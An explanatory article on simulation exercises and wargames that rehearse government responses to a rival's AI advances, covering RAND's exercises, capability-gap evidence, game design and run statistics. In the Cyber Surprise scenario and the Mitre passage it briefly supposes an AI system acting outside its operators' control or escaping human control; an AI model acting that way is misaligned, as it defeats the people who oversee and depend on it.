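# Simulation exercises for testing responses to a rival's rapid AI progress

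## What the exercises are and what they are meant to prepare for

Governments, think tanks and AI safety groups run simulation exercises in which people decide how to respond when a rival country or company seems to be pulling ahead in AI. Many of the published exercises concern the United States and China. The players are usually officials, researchers or company staff, and they work from a scenario the organisers have written.

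These exercises rehearse how a government might respond to reports of a large advance in a rival's AI programme. Advisers may have only days to make a recommendation, without having seen the rival's system or knowing whether the reports reflect a real advance or a boast. They can recommend a crash programme, talks, sabotage or waiting, and each would be a mistake under some reading of the evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions at RAND, an American policy research institute, built around a similar decision. Players had to advise the President after learning that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but experts dispute the definition and different games use different ones.

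Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, argue that the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to specify in advance, that crises and incidents will probably shape American policy more than early lawmaking will. A government can still work out beforehand what it would need to know in such a crisis, what capabilities it would want and which plans it should already have ready. Helping with that is a fairly modest aim for an exercise. A more ambitious organiser would want to find out which response works, but it is much less clear that a game can show this. It may only bring out the options and the disagreements about them.

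### The parts of a game

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict or competition and then face consequences determined by rules, umpires or other players. A tabletop exercise is a looser format in which a group talks through a scenario, often with few or no formal rules. In practice, people use "game" for both.

A run is one playing of a game with one group of participants. Organisers repeat a scenario with different groups because one group's choices may reflect who took part more than the problem itself. A facilitator leads each session. In RAND's crisis exercises, which involve 10 to 16 people and last two hours, the facilitator often plays the National Security Advisor chairing a meeting. The players take on senior government posts but don't have to imitate anyone who has held them. Notetakers record the discussion. Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report,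 which describes what the players did and draws conclusions from it. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has held hundreds of simulations about advanced AI.

Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. Say the American team orders a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre. Somebody has to decide whether the attack works, how many months it sets back the Chinese programme and whether Beijing finds out who did it. A designer can write a table of odds and have the players roll dice, or an umpire (in many games the facilitator) can make a judgment on the spot. Either way, the result depends on what the designer or umpire believes about AI, and there is little history to check those beliefs against. RAND's two-turn exercises largely avoid this problem because the designers write the second turn before anyone has played the first, but this also means that players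 don't find out where their own choice would have led.

The rival team plays the competitor. It may consist of other players, specialists on the country in question, or software. Some tabletop exercises have no rival team, and the competitor then does only what the scenario's author has written.

### Who makes the decisions

People often confuse games with written scenarios, forecasts and computer simulations. The easiest way to tell them apart is to look at who makes the decisions.

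In a written scenario, the writers make every decision. In *AI 2027*, a well-known and detailed story about the arrival of very advanced AI, the president, company bosses and Chinese officials do what Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors found most plausible. A forecast gives a date or a probability for an event and contains no such decisions. It can differ from a scenario by the same people. The *AI 2027* team published a separate forecast of when AGI would arrive, and their median date was somewhat later than the date in the story, which was closer to the outcome they thought single most likely. In a computer simulation, a program applies fixed rules to the numbers the modeller enters, and a president's choice is one of those inputs. The modeller can run the simulation ten thousand times, which nobody can do with a room full of officials.

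In a game, the decisions are made by people who don't know how it will end and who may do something the designer never thought of, which is the main reason to hold one. This distinction has blurred a little now that software can also play. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a game in which an AI agent played China and targeted the logistics firms on which the American military depends.

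### How news of a rival's gain arrives

Every game of this type starts with evidence of a capability gain, meaning an increase in what a country's or company's AI systems can do, whether or not outsiders can see it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress towards the most advanced models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. Evidence exists, but each kind leaves out something important to decision-makers.

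The most visible kind is a public release. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. In April CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had put another Chinese company's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems. Kimi K3 finished ahead of a model that had been the flagship of the American developer Anthropic until June, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed far faster than expected. The results of cyberattack tests by British and American government institutes came out a week later. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. By mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes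 technology gap with US* (2026), newer models had pushed Kimi K3 from third to ninth place in one widely used ranking. The cyber tests cover only one ability, so they don't prove that the early alarm was wrong. But an official who had to advise a president on 20 July would have heard the alarm without having the test results. A release also shows only the minimum a developer can do, since it may be keeping a better model to itself.

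How close a rival appears depends heavily on the choice of test, even though test scores look more exact. When the Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported a score of 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, just above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Both pairs of numbers are in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and an honest briefing could use either. Public tests may also understate the gap in general. A comparison on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Part of that difference could come from the outside hosting services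 that some testers use to run the Chinese models.

Chip purchases are harder to hide than software, so an analyst might count compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to one, but Chinese models trail by only about six months. Copying seems to explain much of the difference. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that an advantage of this size should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence for that estimate is thin, but an analyst who knew only the chip counts might have expected a lead twice as long as the real one. Chips that are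 smuggled into China or that Chinese companies rent abroad also make the count harder.

Espionage can in principle provide better evidence. A spy who copied a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would let their own side run and examine the system, though only as it was on the day of the theft. Plans and budgets are much weaker evidence. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who worry about China's progress often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the overall situation. The $200 billion programme in RAND's scenario is an ambition in this sense, since the players learned only of a decision to try by a set deadline.

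The last way for a government to find out about a rival's AI capability is to be attacked with it. Smith and colleagues report a different RAND scenario in which a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government struggles to establish who is behind it. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent acting on its own. After an attack, a government knows that somebody has a capability, but it may not know who has it or what else they can do.

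### How far apart the two countries are

Estimates available in late 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models between three and nine months behind the best American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a public American model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, in data that run to the end of 2025. It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. On cyber abilities, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models from the first half of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models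 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured six to seven for the later GLM-5.3. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the overall gap might grow to nine months, because Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to distil. These comparisons date a model by its public release, so they probably understate what the leading developers hold. A personal estimate in ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. OpenAI has since published internal measurements of how well its models predict text, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a further gap between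 the newest public model and the next internal one.

### What the players can do about it

A game may offer a government some version of these responses:

- Speed up. The government can put capital into its own developers, relax energy regulation or open up classified data to them. Players in RAND's sessions raised all of these.
- Restrict chips. This covers export controls and the newer rules on renting. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that one Chinese developer has already pushed back its releases for lack of advanced chips.
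- Tighten security, so that a rival can't steal weights or distil models. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, ChinaTalk reports, but the company expects attackers to find ways around them.
- Negotiate, which may mean giving up part of a lead in exchange for limits on both sides.
- Sabotage the rival's programme. A preventive attack is any use of sabotage, cyberattack or military force to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage.
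- Wait for better evidence, and perhaps slow down in the meantime.

How players act depends largely on whether they expect a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from reaching a capability before the rival does. Players who expect one will find it hard to wait, while others will doubt that a lead of a few months is worth risking a war.

Waiting also raises the question of how much of its lead a country can safely give up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian, who quotes him, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. ChinaTalk's author thinks the usual fear is overdone. If about six months of Chinese developers' progress comes from following closely behind American ones, then American companies that held back their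 models for an extra six months would also deprive their followers of about six months of new models to learn from. So a game designer who has the rival advance at a fixed speed, whatever the Americans do, has largely assumed that waiting loses.

A developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, has its own choices. It can release a model sooner than planned. It can relax its safeguards to save time, or keep them and accept the delay, as Z.ai did when it put off publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to finish safety tests. It can ask the state for help, as an American company does in the second turn of RAND's AGI scenario after crossing a threshold that it claims is AGI. It can also coordinate with its competitors. OpenAI published its internal measurements partly as a step towards shared safety standards, even though they give competitors a clearer picture of where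 the company stands.

Players can lose some of these options partway through a game. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. The ministers had some leverage over the model in the first turn. They lost it in the second, when a competing model appeared with equal capabilities, few safety constraints and open weights.

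## What a game can show and what it cannot

A designer has to decide which question the game should answer before writing a scenario. Elizabeth Bartels, a RAND researcher who designs and studies wargames, explains in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce a specific hypothesis. For example, a designer could ask broadly how Washington should respond if China gets ahead in AI, or ask whether advisers recommend sabotage more often when they believe the rival's lead will last. The second, more focused question needs a different game and many more runs.

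### Four kinds of question

Bartels later sorted policy games into four types. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) traces them to two distinctions: whether the organisers want to understand a problem or address it, and whether research on it is at an early or a mature stage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) briefly defines each type, and each is easy to match with a question about a rival's AI gain.

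Organisers use a system exploration game to understand a new problem by drawing out how experts think it works and how it might develop. They could ask, for instance, who in Washington would hear first that a Chinese developer had automated most of its own research, and what those people would want to check before telling the President. RAND's crisis exercises come closest to this type. Smith and colleagues justify them by arguing that games are useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter or how they relate to each other.

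An alternative conditions game tests how a factor chosen in advance affects decisions. The organisers vary that factor between groups and compare the results. For example, they might tell some groups that the rival is two months ahead and others that it is a year ahead, then count how many groups in each set recommend a cyberattack.

An innovation game is a search for new options. The players might have to work out what the United States could offer China, other than chips, in return for inspections of data centres. One run can be enough, because an idea that comes up only once can still be good. According to RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*, the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow arose from a RAND game in 1961, though this is a brochure promoting RAND's games and may overstate the game's role.

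In an evaluation game, the organisers judge the players' actions against a standard. For example, a game could test whether officials following a government's plan for stolen model weights can disconnect the affected data centre within six hours. If they fail because nobody in the room has the authority to give the order, one run is enough to expose the problem. Success is weaker evidence, since the scenario may have been easy. A choice between negotiation and sabotage is much harder to evaluate this way, because the designer would need to know the right answer, and experts disagree about it.

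Organisers can mislead readers when they run one type of game and report it as another. For example, six groups might explore a crisis, five might choose a crash programme, and the organisers might then recommend one in their summary. Readers would take the groups' choices as a test of the response, although the game was designed to explore the problem.

### What people learn by playing

Researchers at RAND were already arguing about the value of crisis games in 1964. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones set out their views in drafts circulated through the internal mail, and how Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still current. Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, defended the games. His central point, which is hard to dispute, was that an analyst working alone can't list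 the things that would never occur to them, but another player may bring one up.

*How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) retells Schelling's example of a game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. During play, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as people had thought, because households cooked with kerosene and aircraft can burn it. The value of this discovery doesn't depend on whether the game was realistic, because the game only had to get somebody to think of the kerosene, and anyone could check the supply afterwards.

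Parson, a policy scholar writing about climate change, adds a reason why other methods miss such things. When a few large actors respond to each other, predicting the effect of one actor's decision requires some view of how the others will react. The effect of an American carbon tax, for example, depends partly on how the oil exporters in OPEC respond. Modellers usually have to fix such reactions in advance, and members of official expert panels are reluctant to speculate about them because someone present may take offence. In a game, the organisers can give OPEC's decision to a player who has to look after its interests. In a 1990 simulation of reforms to Britain's National Health Service, the players who bought care ran into budget pressure and pushed hospitals to lower its quality. The reformers hadn't anticipated that the new bodies would need to agree on measures of quality beforehand.

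Likewise, much about a decision to tighten chip exports depends on whether Beijing stockpiles, smuggles, retaliates or offers a deal. The person playing Beijing is still guessing how it would react. Parson claims only that watching people act under constraints gives more useful insights into such reactions than speculation does, even speculation by the same people.

Peter Perla and ED McGrady, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, are more interested in how a game affects its players. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) calls a game a synthetic experience. Players are responsible for their decisions and feel some of the stress of a real crisis, which may prepare them even for a crisis that differs in its details from the one they played. To show how strongly a story can affect a decision-maker, the paper cites *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism that reportedly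 affected President Clinton more than anything he had learned from official sources. The White House also ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998, and Clinton later asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism.

But a gripping story can do this whether or not it is accurate. Clinton asked intelligence experts to assess the novel's credibility, but a player who has just lost a simulated AI race to China may not think to ask for a similar check. Perla and McGrady accept that games can change people for good or ill. Parson warns that a game's vividness makes people too confident in its lessons, although he notes that they are just as confident in lessons from their own careers, which are also very small samples.

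Parson is particularly doubtful about using games to teach decision-makers what a problem is like. According to a 2007 blog review of his chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, he argues that the designer must already have true and lasting insights to build into the game, and that practical factors the officials understand better must not outweigh them. A designer who wants to teach logistics can probably meet these conditions, but they are much harder to meet when the game depends on how quickly AI will improve once it does most AI research. If the designer's assumption about that speed is wrong, officials could come away with strong intuitions that don't fit the real problem.

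### Why the outcome is not a forecast

Parson says the main things games can't do are predict events and test hypotheses, and he thinks organisers who use them for either are likely to make serious errors. Designers and players both bring biases, and each run is a single sample of a complicated event, so much of what happens in it won't generalise. The designer or umpire also decides outcomes based on their own beliefs, so a game in which most cyberattacks succeed provides no evidence about real cyberattacks.

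Designers also disagree about how a game should work. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each developed a game about the Cold War. The mathematicians' players chose from fixed types of move, and rules determined the consequences. The social scientists let players propose any move and had a moderator decide what happened. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians relied on game theory and economic models of deterrence, while the social scientists wanted to understand how people use intuition and judgment. Anyone reading the results of either game would therefore need to know which approach produced them.

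Some organisers have drawn policy conclusions anyway. Parson describes an American Air Force game whose director concluded that the United States could force concessions from the Soviet Union by using nuclear weapons selectively against military targets, without setting off a general nuclear war. Nobody has tested that conclusion. A game about sabotaging a rival's data centres could produce a similarly convenient finding that the sabotage would not escalate into a wider conflict.

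Researchers at the Hoover Institution, which runs its own wargames, say that games don't predict what will happen in a crisis but can help explain how and why a particular outcome came about. *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* (Schwabe, 1994) describes the output of a good game as "increased understanding". That is a reasonable aim, though it is difficult to tell afterwards whether anyone has achieved it.

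### What the historical record proves

Perla and McGrady call wargaming's record of success uneven. Their main example of success is the series of games the US Navy ran in the 1920s and 1930s, many of them at the Naval War College. These games helped train the commanders who later won the war in the Pacific. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who led the Pacific Fleet, told the college in 1960 that officers had played the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks.

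The Navy's experience is good evidence that the games prepared people, but weak evidence that games can predict. The officers played for two decades and tried out so many different wars that some were bound to resemble what happened, and nobody could have said in 1935 which ones those would be. The effect of the games is also hard to separate from everything else that helped the Navy win, such as the output of American shipyards. To copy the Navy's success in AI, an organiser would have to run many varied games with the people who will later be in charge, rather than hold a single well-attended afternoon session.

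Perla and McGrady cite a failure that is more relevant to crisis planners. In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency held an exercise about a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. The scenario was about as good a forecast as anyone could ask for, but the exercise doesn't seem to have helped the agency respond effectively. Similarly, an organiser who correctly predicts the timing and nature of a Chinese breakthrough may still do little to help the government deal with it.

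In a footnote that draws on earlier work by Paul Bracken, Parson reports that the Japanese navy rigged its games before the Battle of Midway and used the results to mislead senior decision-makers into authorising the operation. Japan lost four aircraft carriers in the battle, in June 1942. We can learn little about honest games from this failure, because they might have given a better warning. But someone who controls the adjudication can use a game in this way to get permission for a plan they already favour, and the risk is just as real when the plan is a crash programme or a cyberattack.

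None of these cases settles the dispute over whether games can predict real events. People remember the games that were strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong, and nobody knows how many fell in between. A fair test would need a large set of games whose organisers wrote down what they expected before the real events happened. The Hoover Institution is building an open archive of wargames and their data, which may eventually make such a test possible.

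### Games as experiments

Some researchers have tried to get around the problem by running games as experiments. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021) lists their priorities as iteration, control and generalisable results. They play the same game many times, randomly assign groups to slightly different conditions, and keep everything else the same. If there are enough groups and their behaviour differs between conditions, the researchers can attribute the difference to the condition they changed. This is the strictest form of Bartels's alternative conditions game.

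The best-known example, on cyber weapons and nuclear war, is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which divided 580 players into 115 teams of mostly four to six. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, meaning a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and prevent a launch. Others learned that they had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had an exploit against them. The rest had both or neither.

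The full game had two scenarios and took about three hours, though some groups played only the first. For each scenario, a team chose actions from a list of 16 and wrote a joint plan. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
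|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Schneider and colleagues found that teams with an exploit took the most risks. They attributed this to overconfidence, since both handouts described the cyber weapon in nearly identical and equally uncertain terms. They found little sign of what many scholars had expected to be the main danger, that a country unsure whether it can still launch its weapons might use them early for fear of losing them. In surveys, many players with only a vulnerability said that it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons.

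Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. About 9 per cent of the teams that played the second scenario used nuclear weapons in it. That is about ten teams at most, and all of them had the exploit. About half of the teams had the exploit, so if nine teams used nuclear weapons and the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would have it is roughly one in 500. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario is much less convincing. With about 57 teams in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that size around one time in five. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to about three teams, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

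Most AI exercises begin with news that the rival has gained something. If the cyber result carries over, designers should worry at least as much about what players do when they think their own side is ahead. It is far from certain that it does, because a cyber weapon that works only for a limited time isn't the same as a lead in AI research. To find out, organisers would have to vary how far ahead the players' own side appears to be, as well as how threatening the rival looks.

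To keep the teams comparable, Schneider and colleagues left out the opponent and the adjudication, and they told players that the second scenario didn't depend on what they had done in the first. As a result, no team saw how the neighbour reacted, and the study couldn't provide the surprises that Schelling and Parson value. The exploit was also a deliberate worst case. The researchers admit that such a powerful one is unlikely unless a country has built a very centralised command system with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a follow-up article, argues that earlier work overlooked the structure of the network under attack.

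Players also brought in beliefs of their own. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams whose briefing included no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Something similar could easily happen in an AI game. If a designer tells half the teams that their country has no secret model in reserve, some of those players may not believe it.

### How many runs it takes

Schneider and colleagues could use statistics because they had more than a hundred teams. Most organisers have only a handful. RAND, for instance, ran its $200 billion scenario six times. If five out of six groups escalate in a crisis game, the standard exact method gives a 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate of about 36 per cent to over 99 per cent, which is too wide to establish a strong tendency.

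The lower end of the interval is the escalation rate at which five or more groups out of six would escalate only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would escalate only 2.5 per cent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with nearly every group escalating, but also with most groups not escalating. Even if all six had escalated, the interval would start at about 54 per cent. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If the organiser invited six groups of hawks, the true rate among presidential advisers could lie outside it.

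Comparing two conditions takes more runs. Say that groups who believe the rival's lead is permanent escalate 80 per cent of the time, and groups who believe it is temporary escalate 40 per cent of the time. That would be an enormous difference by the standards of social science. The researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when no difference exists. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition is:

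n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.4)² ≈ 22.3

Here 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen false-alarm risk and power, and 0.6 is the average of the two rates. Rounding up gives 23 runs per condition, or 46 in all. A stricter calculation that corrects for small samples gives about 28 per condition. If the true rates were 60 and 40 per cent, which is still a large difference, the same formula would give 97 per condition.

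Each group should count as one result, however many players it has, because its members made one decision together. They heard the same briefing and the same arguments, and one persuasive former general could have swayed the whole room. If five of six 12-person groups escalated, counting this as 60 of 72 players would wrongly narrow the interval to between 73 and 91 per cent. In Schneider and colleagues' game, one player who pushed for nuclear use reported that the rest of the team had overruled and impeached him or her. Counting that player's private view as a separate result would misrepresent what the team decided.

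Surveying players privately yields less information than surveying the same number of independent people, because answers within a group will still resemble each other after two hours of shared discussion. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of the group and r measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for complete agreement. With groups of 12 and an r of 0.5, the divisor is 6.5, so 72 players provide about as much information as 11 independent people. If each group makes a joint decision, r is effectively 1, and the 72 players provide only as much information as six independent people.

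Smith and colleagues at RAND say they will judge which policies are best only after running an individual scenario a sufficiently large number of times. For now, they report the issues and missing capabilities that players identified. Running a game 46 times with 12 people in each run would take 552 players, nearly as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited. An organiser with a fixed number of volunteers can get more runs by making the groups smaller, but a group of four does not simulate a National Security Council meeting well.

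## Staging a crisis meeting after a rival's breakthrough

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players meet as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in an emergency, and recommend a response to a sudden development in AI. RAND has used the format for scenarios about a pandemic, unemployment and energy, among others. The scenarios Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise begin with news of a Chinese advance.

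### How the two hours run

The players don't have to prepare anything. An expert briefs them on the intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and they can ask questions. They then discuss what the United States should try to achieve, review the courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend one to the President. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

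The second turn takes place later, a week later in one of the scenarios, and the crisis has usually got worse. The expert gives a second briefing and the group discusses its options again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reassess their first decision given what they have learned since. Some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.

According to Smith and colleagues, notetakers look for the issues on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the playbooks (response plans written in advance) they wanted. Notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implies. If a group spends half an hour arguing about who launched an attack, the analysts can list fast attribution as a missing capability even if nobody asked for it. This makes the notes more useful, but some of the findings then depend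 on the analysts' interpretation.

RAND kept the format small so that it could repeat the exercise with many different audiences, because nobody yet knows which kinds of expertise will matter most in an AI crisis.

### An older exercise about a newer technology

In 1995, RAND took the "Day After" method it had used to study nuclear proliferation and applied it to attacks on computer networks, in support of a new Pentagon board on the subject. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs between January and June 1995. Senior officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries played through a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia, set around the year 2000, in which the attacks also reached the United States.

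Like AI today, the subject was new and technical, and few senior policymakers knew much about it. Molander and colleagues warned that the government might not know when an attack was under way or who was behind it, which is also the main difficulty in two of the AI scenarios below. Players widely agreed that someone in the Executive Office of the President should lead the response.

Players didn't agree on how serious the threat was, but during the exercise they almost always came to see it as more serious. Molander and colleagues say the same happened to them. The players may have been learning about a real danger they had underestimated, or spending hours in a frightening story may make anyone more frightened. To tell these explanations apart, RAND would have needed a comparison group that spent the same time reading about network attacks without playing.

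### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots opens with an intelligence report about China's $200 billion push for AGI. In the second turn, a leading American developer claims to have already achieved AGI and asks the government for direct support. Predd and colleagues published the results of the exercise's six runs in October 2025.

In both turns the players have to act on a technical claim they can't check. A Chinese plan to reach AGI in 12 months implies that somebody in Beijing thinks this is possible, and that person may be wrong. The American company makes its claim openly, but it wants something from the government, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Players stressed that the government needs to understand the most advanced AI at home and abroad. They also wanted a framework for dealing with developers that officials could use when a company makes a request like this one. Players in other scenarios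 had similar concerns. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), which covers 26 games about economic disruption, recommends that the government learn to evaluate advanced models itself instead of relying on what developers report.

Much of the players' disagreement about what to do came down to whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage more seriously considered options that would help American developers but could destabilise relations with China, including in a crisis. They also favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. The group had no way to settle the question. Players debated exactly how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to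 assess quickly whether an advantage would last.

Players' views on safety also affected what they wanted to do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an entente with China, an understanding short of an alliance.

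Players also differed on how much time they had, depending on what they meant by AGI. Some definitions require only that a system match people at every intellectual task, while others emphasise an ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. A player using the first kind of definition might expect the consequences to take years, while one using the second could easily conclude that the President must act before the usual committees have met. They could give opposite advice even if they accepted every fact in the same briefing.

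If China's lead would be permanent and China would use it to harm the United States, there is a strong case for racing, which is clear without a game. It is more useful to learn that people asked to advise on the same crisis disagreed about whether these conditions would hold, and that their advice depended on their views. Before it has to decide anything, a government could, for instance, commission research on how long a lead in AGI would last.

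But the six runs can't show which belief led to a player's advice, because the beliefs tend to go together. Someone who expects a permanent lead will probably also think that time is short. Some players may also have wanted to race from the start and found the first-mover argument convenient. An organiser could separate these explanations with an alternative conditions game, in which some groups are told that any lead would be temporary and others that it would last.

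Halfway through Two Moonshots, the players' own side seems to pull ahead, which further complicates the exercise. Schneider and colleagues' experiment with cyber weapons gave some reason to worry about how people behave when they think they hold an advantage, and the second turn puts players in roughly that position. But the turns always come in the same order, so if a group became bolder in the second turn, the cause could be the American company's claim or just the hour the group had already spent talking about a Chinese threat.

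Outside the exercises, RAND vice president Jim Mitre has also discussed the choice between racing China and reaching an understanding with it, in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash programme like the Manhattan Project would make sense for a government that cares only about being first, but it might provoke China into racing as well. A moratorium would reduce the risk that an AI escapes human control, but it might let China get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. Players in the economic games also raised a domestic trade-off: adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could weaken the country's economic and political position.

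Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest a way to avoid relying entirely on either course. They argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives countries into an all-out race. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, however the race goes. This should appeal to advisers who don't know whether a lead would last, but less to those convinced that it would, since they think no defence will be good enough. RAND could add the proposal to the staff papers in a future run and see whether players from both camps accept it.

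### Cyber Surprise

China has a working system in Cyber Surprise, rather than only a plan as in Two Moonshots, and the Americans learn about the system's abilities partly from their own losses. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions held in 2025 and is the fullest public account outside RAND.

In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering. It can analyse code, write code and repair vulnerabilities. As the system comes into use, the United States begins to lose its longstanding access to Chinese networks. This access depended on flaws in Chinese software, which somebody is now fixing faster than anyone has before.

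Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption to its computer systems just before a major typhoon, which threatens its communications and chip production. The evidence points towards Beijing but isn't conclusive. The Chinese government might have ordered the attacks, an AI system might be acting outside its operators' control, or somebody else might be taking advantage of the confusion.

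Many players wanted to escalate. They argued for sabotaging the Chinese system, or for using whatever access to Chinese networks remained before that disappeared too. Some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which they thought could justify risking retaliation.

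The reasoning behind "use it or lose it" can be set out in a simple model. Suppose the committee can strike now or wait a week, and that by then it will know for certain who was responsible. Let h be the chance that Beijing is behind the attacks and s the chance that the access will still work in a week. V is the benefit of a strike if Beijing is responsible, and C is the harm done by a strike if it isn't. Striking now is worth h × V − (1 − h) × C on average. Waiting is worth s × h × V, because the committee will strike only if Beijing turns out to be responsible and the access has survived. Striking now is therefore better when:

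h × (1 − s) × V > (1 − h) × C

Suppose there is an even chance that Beijing is responsible. If the access is 90 per cent likely to survive the week, a correct strike has to do ten times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. If it is only 20 per cent likely to survive, 1.25 times as much is enough. The argument for striking is stronger in the second case only because the access is more likely to be lost, since the chance that China is guilty is the same in both. A rival can therefore bring an attack on itself simply by repairing its own software.

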